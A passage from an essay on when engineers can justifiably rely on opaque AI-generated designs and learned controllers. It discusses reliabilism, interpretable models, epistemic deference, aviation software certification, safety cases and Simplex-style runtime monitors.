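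Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, applied it to medical AI. A simulation implements equations that people wrote down, so they can verify that the program solves those equations. But a neural network used to find cracks in concrete has no such equations to check against, so more of the evidence has to come from the other sources.

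### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine seems to show that people can rely on a treatment without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone could explain its effect, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Defenders of opaque AI conclude that a careful trial is a better reason to rely on something than a convincing explanation of why it should work.

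The comparison with drugs is a good one, but AI designs would have to meet a high standard to earn the same trust. Each new drug has to pass its own trials, however many good drugs its maker has already produced, and roughly nine out of ten that enter development never win approval. Every pill of a drug also contains the same molecule, so trial results carry over from one packet to the next, whereas Thompson's best circuit scored lower when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Even long use may not reveal a rare danger. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for about 80 years before they linked it to Reye's syndrome, an illness that can kill children.

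Medicine relies on trials partly because knowledge of the body is so incomplete, but structural engineers have theories that predict how a bridge will behave under a load nobody has put on it. An engineer who ignored the bending formulas because doctors manage without an equivalent would be discarding good evidence.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions call for models people can understand from the start, because explaining a black box afterwards tends to prolong bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. One of her examples, a short list of rules, predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years using only age, sex and previous offences. It is about as accurate as a secret commercial system that American courts have used. Where a readable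 model does just as well, there is little reason to accept an unreadable one. Google's engineers made a similar choice when they preferred AlphaEvolve's job-assignment formula over a neural network.

Reading a model can reveal dangerous flaws, as a medical case shows. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. The most accurate, a neural network, ranked people with asthma as less at risk than average. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct how asthma affected the predicted risk.

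As the other side replies, the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and the mistake would be using it for something else. But people notice such mistakes more easily when they can read the model. Suppose a city inspects its old iron bridges every month, and a network learns from city records that, thanks to these inspections, the bridges rarely fail. A readable model would show "old iron bridge" lowering the risk, and somebody would probably ask why before the council cut the inspections.

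Rudin's argument is weaker where no design that people can understand performs as well. The Princeton group's tool can produce conventional layouts that are easier to debug, but engineers who want the highest performance have to accept the strange ones. Rudin's argument also applies mainly to models that go on making decisions. Once an amplifier is built, the network that helped design it is no longer involved, and engineers can test the amplifier itself.

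### Deferring to an AI as an expert

Most people already rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't follow. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) asks whether they should treat a very accurate AI the same way. One view is that the AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons altogether. Suppose an AI judges whether welds are sound with 95% accuracy, a human inspector does so with 80% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 23% of the welds, and the AI will be right in roughly five out of six of those cases, so an inspector who overrules it will usually make the result worse.

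Lange thinks complete replacement goes too far, because the AI may have missed something the user knows. He proposes that she defer by default, but hold back if any of these apply:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- She has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider.

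An engineer who has seen rust that is missing from the AI's data would therefore be right to overrule its figure for a bridge's safe load. The hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang suggested that this is difficult, because people who read the AI's reasoning made less use of what only they knew. Lange expects few current AI systems to earn this kind of deference, though he thinks some narrow systems for reading medical images come close.

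*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) adds that a system needs more than accuracy on average. It should also indicate when an answer goes beyond what it does well, let users inspect and contest the answer, and take users' own knowledge seriously. For example, a network that had learned to size joists only from spans of up to 6 metres would indicate its limit by refusing to size a 12-metre joist. These are principles that have not been made into a tested measure.

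### Which past cases count?

All these views depend on a record of past performance, and it is often unclear which record applies. Suppose an AI has designed 1,000 circuits, and an engineer is considering its latest, a tiled amplifier for 28 gigahertz:

| Past designs she might count | Number tried | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| All circuits by this AI | 1,000 | 97% |
| Its radio amplifiers | 50 | 90% |
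| Its tiled amplifiers above 20 gigahertz | 5 | 60% |
| Earlier units of this exact layout | 0 | Unknown |

All the rows are accurate, but they lead to very different forecasts. The large groups consist mostly of circuits unlike the new one, and the groups of similar designs are too small to support a confident forecast. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is probably the hardest objection to reliabilism. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method that has worked well in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one, but they give no rule for deciding where a domain ends. Lange's condition about validated domains doesn't provide one either.

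The engineer can narrow the choice by asking what makes such designs fail. Radio waves at 28 gigahertz are about 11 millimetres long, a tenth of their length at 2.8 gigahertz, so the same error in the metal matters more. Successes at low frequencies are therefore a poor guide to how a 28-gigahertz design will perform. She needs to know some electromagnetism to see this, but not why the layout works or how the AI chose it. So reliabilism still requires some understanding, because somebody has to understand the field well enough to say which past cases are alike.

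She can also rely on the check's track record instead of the designer's. A power meter has measured thousands of amplifiers of every kind, and an odd pattern of metal doesn't change how the meter works. Likewise, Lean's kernel checks a proof from a new AI the same way it checks any other. I think this is the best answer to the objection, but it fails if the new design also makes the check unreliable.

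De Havilland tested a cabin section of the Comet, the first jet airliner, by pressurising it repeatedly, and it lasted for more than 15,000 cycles. But two Comets broke up in 1954 after only about 1,300 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier put the same test section under much higher pressure, which stretched the metal slightly at the window corners and made it more resistant to cracks. Using one section for both tests had seemed sensible, but it hid how this new kind of aircraft would fail.

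### Are people any easier to understand?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics hold AI to a standard people don't meet. A judge can give reasons that justify her decision to the people it affects, but those reasons don't describe what went on in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they want the explanation to give reasons like the judge's rather than describe the system's inner workings.

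Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of them, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. None mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. People seem to forgive this in each other. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), Bonezzi's team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

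Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. The second looks doubtful, because two decision-makers can be equally opaque and still require different amounts of evidence. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

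Engineers know more about how people fail than about how models do. People get tired, misread units and copy old drawings, and firms have procedures for catching the resulting mistakes. Human abilities also tend to go together, so someone who can calculate the load on a bolt can almost certainly count the bolts. Models' abilities are less predictable, and Lange notes that models don't show the hesitation that might warn a colleague. This gap may shrink, since a company can test one model millions of times, which nobody could do with an engineer. But thousands of firms may use the same model. If the model gets a rule about wind wrong, every building that depends on its answer is at risk, whereas if one engineer in a hundred makes the same mistake, roughly one building in a hundred is.

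An engineer can also answer questions, such as why she chose a certain bolt or what would happen if the load doubled. Nisbett and Wilson's work makes her answers look less like a report of her thinking, but they are still useful because a colleague can compare them with the drawing. A model's answers can be useful for the same reason, so the ability to answer questions favours people only to the extent that their answers are better.

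Responsibility is harder to replace. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence or go to court, so she has a strong reason to check it, and injured people have someone to hold to account. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that existing theories, including Durán and Formanek's, fit the way trust works in science. Scientists normally rely on colleagues who can answer for their results, but nobody can answer in that way for steps that no human could examine.

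A person can still take responsibility for using a system whose design nobody understands. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), which is mainly about weapons, compares this person to a dog handler, who can't read the dog's mind but has trained with it, knows its limits and answers for what it does. Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A weapon may hit its targets reliably but do so regardless of the civilians beside them. Taking responsibility means little, though, if the person has no way to check the system.

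Zerilli and colleagues seem right that people shouldn't demand a full record of an AI's thinking. Building authorities ask engineers for drawings and calculations that somebody else can check, never for such a record, and they can ask the same of an AI. But an AI's design may still need more testing than a familiar human one.

### How aviation certifies software

Afroogh and colleagues want scientific communities to agree on protocols for certifying AI systems by their performance. Aviation regulators have certified software for decades, but mainly by examining how people developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Developers of Level A software, whose failure could bring down an aircraft, must meet 71 objectives. None of these objectives requires measuring a failure rate, since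 nobody could run enough tests to establish one.

Many of the objectives concern traceability, which means linking every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code to a requirement. For example:

1. An aircraft requirement states that the autopilot must disconnect within 0.1 seconds if the pilot pushes the control column with a force of more than 100 newtons.
2. A detailed software requirement states that the program reads the force every 0.02 seconds and disconnects after three readings in a row above 100.
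3. A few lines of code do this, and reviewers compare them with the detailed requirement.
4. Tests apply forces just below and just above 100 newtons and time the result.

If the developers find code that no requirement accounts for, they have to remove it or justify it. At level A, their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose reverse thrust is available when the wheels are turning and either the left or the right landing gear is carrying weight. Four well-chosen tests are enough to show this for all three conditions, although the conditions can combine in eight ways.

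Traceability can't correct a bad requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its requirements specified, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

A learned component breaks the chain at the second step. Engineers can require a network to recognise a runway from 5 kilometres away, but they can't translate this into a requirement for each of its million adjustable numbers, because every number affects many answers. Testing every line of code doesn't help much either. The code mostly repeats multiplication and addition, so a single image may run nearly every line and leave almost all of the network's behaviour untested.

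In guidance from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed that developers trace requirements to the training and test data instead of to lines of code. It asks them to define the conditions in which the component will operate, such as distances, weather and light, and then to show that the data cover them. For example, a requirement for runways at dusk would be traced to pictures of runways at dusk. Developers must also keep the test data separate, measure how well the trained network handles new cases and small disturbances, and check it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer.

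EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. A pilot needs to know in time that the system can no longer detect the runway, but doesn't need to know what each neuron did. The agency accepts that engineers may not be able to explain the system's inner workings well enough, and in that case it expects other protection, such as a monitor. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

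### Safety cases and monitors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases suit unfamiliar designs because the developer can choose the evidence but has to explain why it is enough. That freedom also allows poor arguments. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 on board, an inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

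The case for relying on a learned controller can rest on other parts of the system that people do understand. In an arrangement that the computer scientist Lui Sha named Simplex, the learned controller normally flies the aircraft, and a simple conventional controller takes over if a simple monitor detects danger. The monitor has to trigger the switch while the conventional controller can still recover.

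Suppose a drone can fly at up to 12 metres per second and its fallback slows it by 4 metres per second every second. From top speed it needs 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop. Braking may take up to half a second to start, which adds up to 6 metres, and the distance sensor may be wrong by 1 metre. So the monitor must take over as soon as the sensor shows a wall 25 metres ahead. This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds even if the controller flies straight at the wall.

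A limit of 25 metres would make the drone useless in most warehouses. If the monitor also measured speed, it could let a drone moving at 4 metres per second come within 8 metres, provided the drone can't speed up faster than it can brake. Engineers would still have to show that the sensor works on glass walls and that the brakes work in a draught. They would also have to test the fallback in more than calm flight, because it takes over in the hardest situations.

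The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to crash, as has happened when pilots lost consciousness. It works the same way whoever is flying, so it can help however the pilot reasons.

### Three designs compared

The evidence that would justify reliance differs a great deal from one kind of design to another:

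| Design | Evidence that would be enough | What people have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix algorithm | A check of every coefficient, plus timing and rounding errors measured on the intended computer | Why matching coefficients prove the method correct |
| Radio amplifier | Measurements of many units from several batches, over the full range of temperature, voltage and load, and long runs at full power | What makes amplifiers fail and how units vary |
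| Learned flight controller | Proof that the monitor acts in time and the fallback recovers, certification of both, and flight tests of the handover | The monitor, the fallback and how the aircraft moves |

Knowing why the matrix algorithm uses those 48 products adds nothing to the case that it is correct. Checking the amplifier takes more knowledge, because someone has to decide what to measure. Zhou, Chang and Widén's two finished amplifiers are good evidence that their method can work, but a manufacturer would need to test many more units in harsher conditions before selling them. An explanation of the layout would help engineers repair the amplifier and might point to a test they had missed. It isn't essential if a failure only drops some phone calls, but it would matter more in a satellite, where nobody can replace the part.

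It is reasonable to rely on a learned flight controller nobody understands only where the fallback can rescue the aircraft. A conventional autopilot has time to level the wings high above the ground, but it may not a few metres above the runway. There, engineers would need evidence that the learned controller itself is safe, and testing and current proof tools would rarely provide enough. EASA's 2024 guidance also doesn't cover systems that learn by trial and error, as many learned controllers do. The landing would therefore need a controller simple enough to analyse. An airline could reasonably let the learned controller fly the cruise, under a monitor, and use the conventional one to land.
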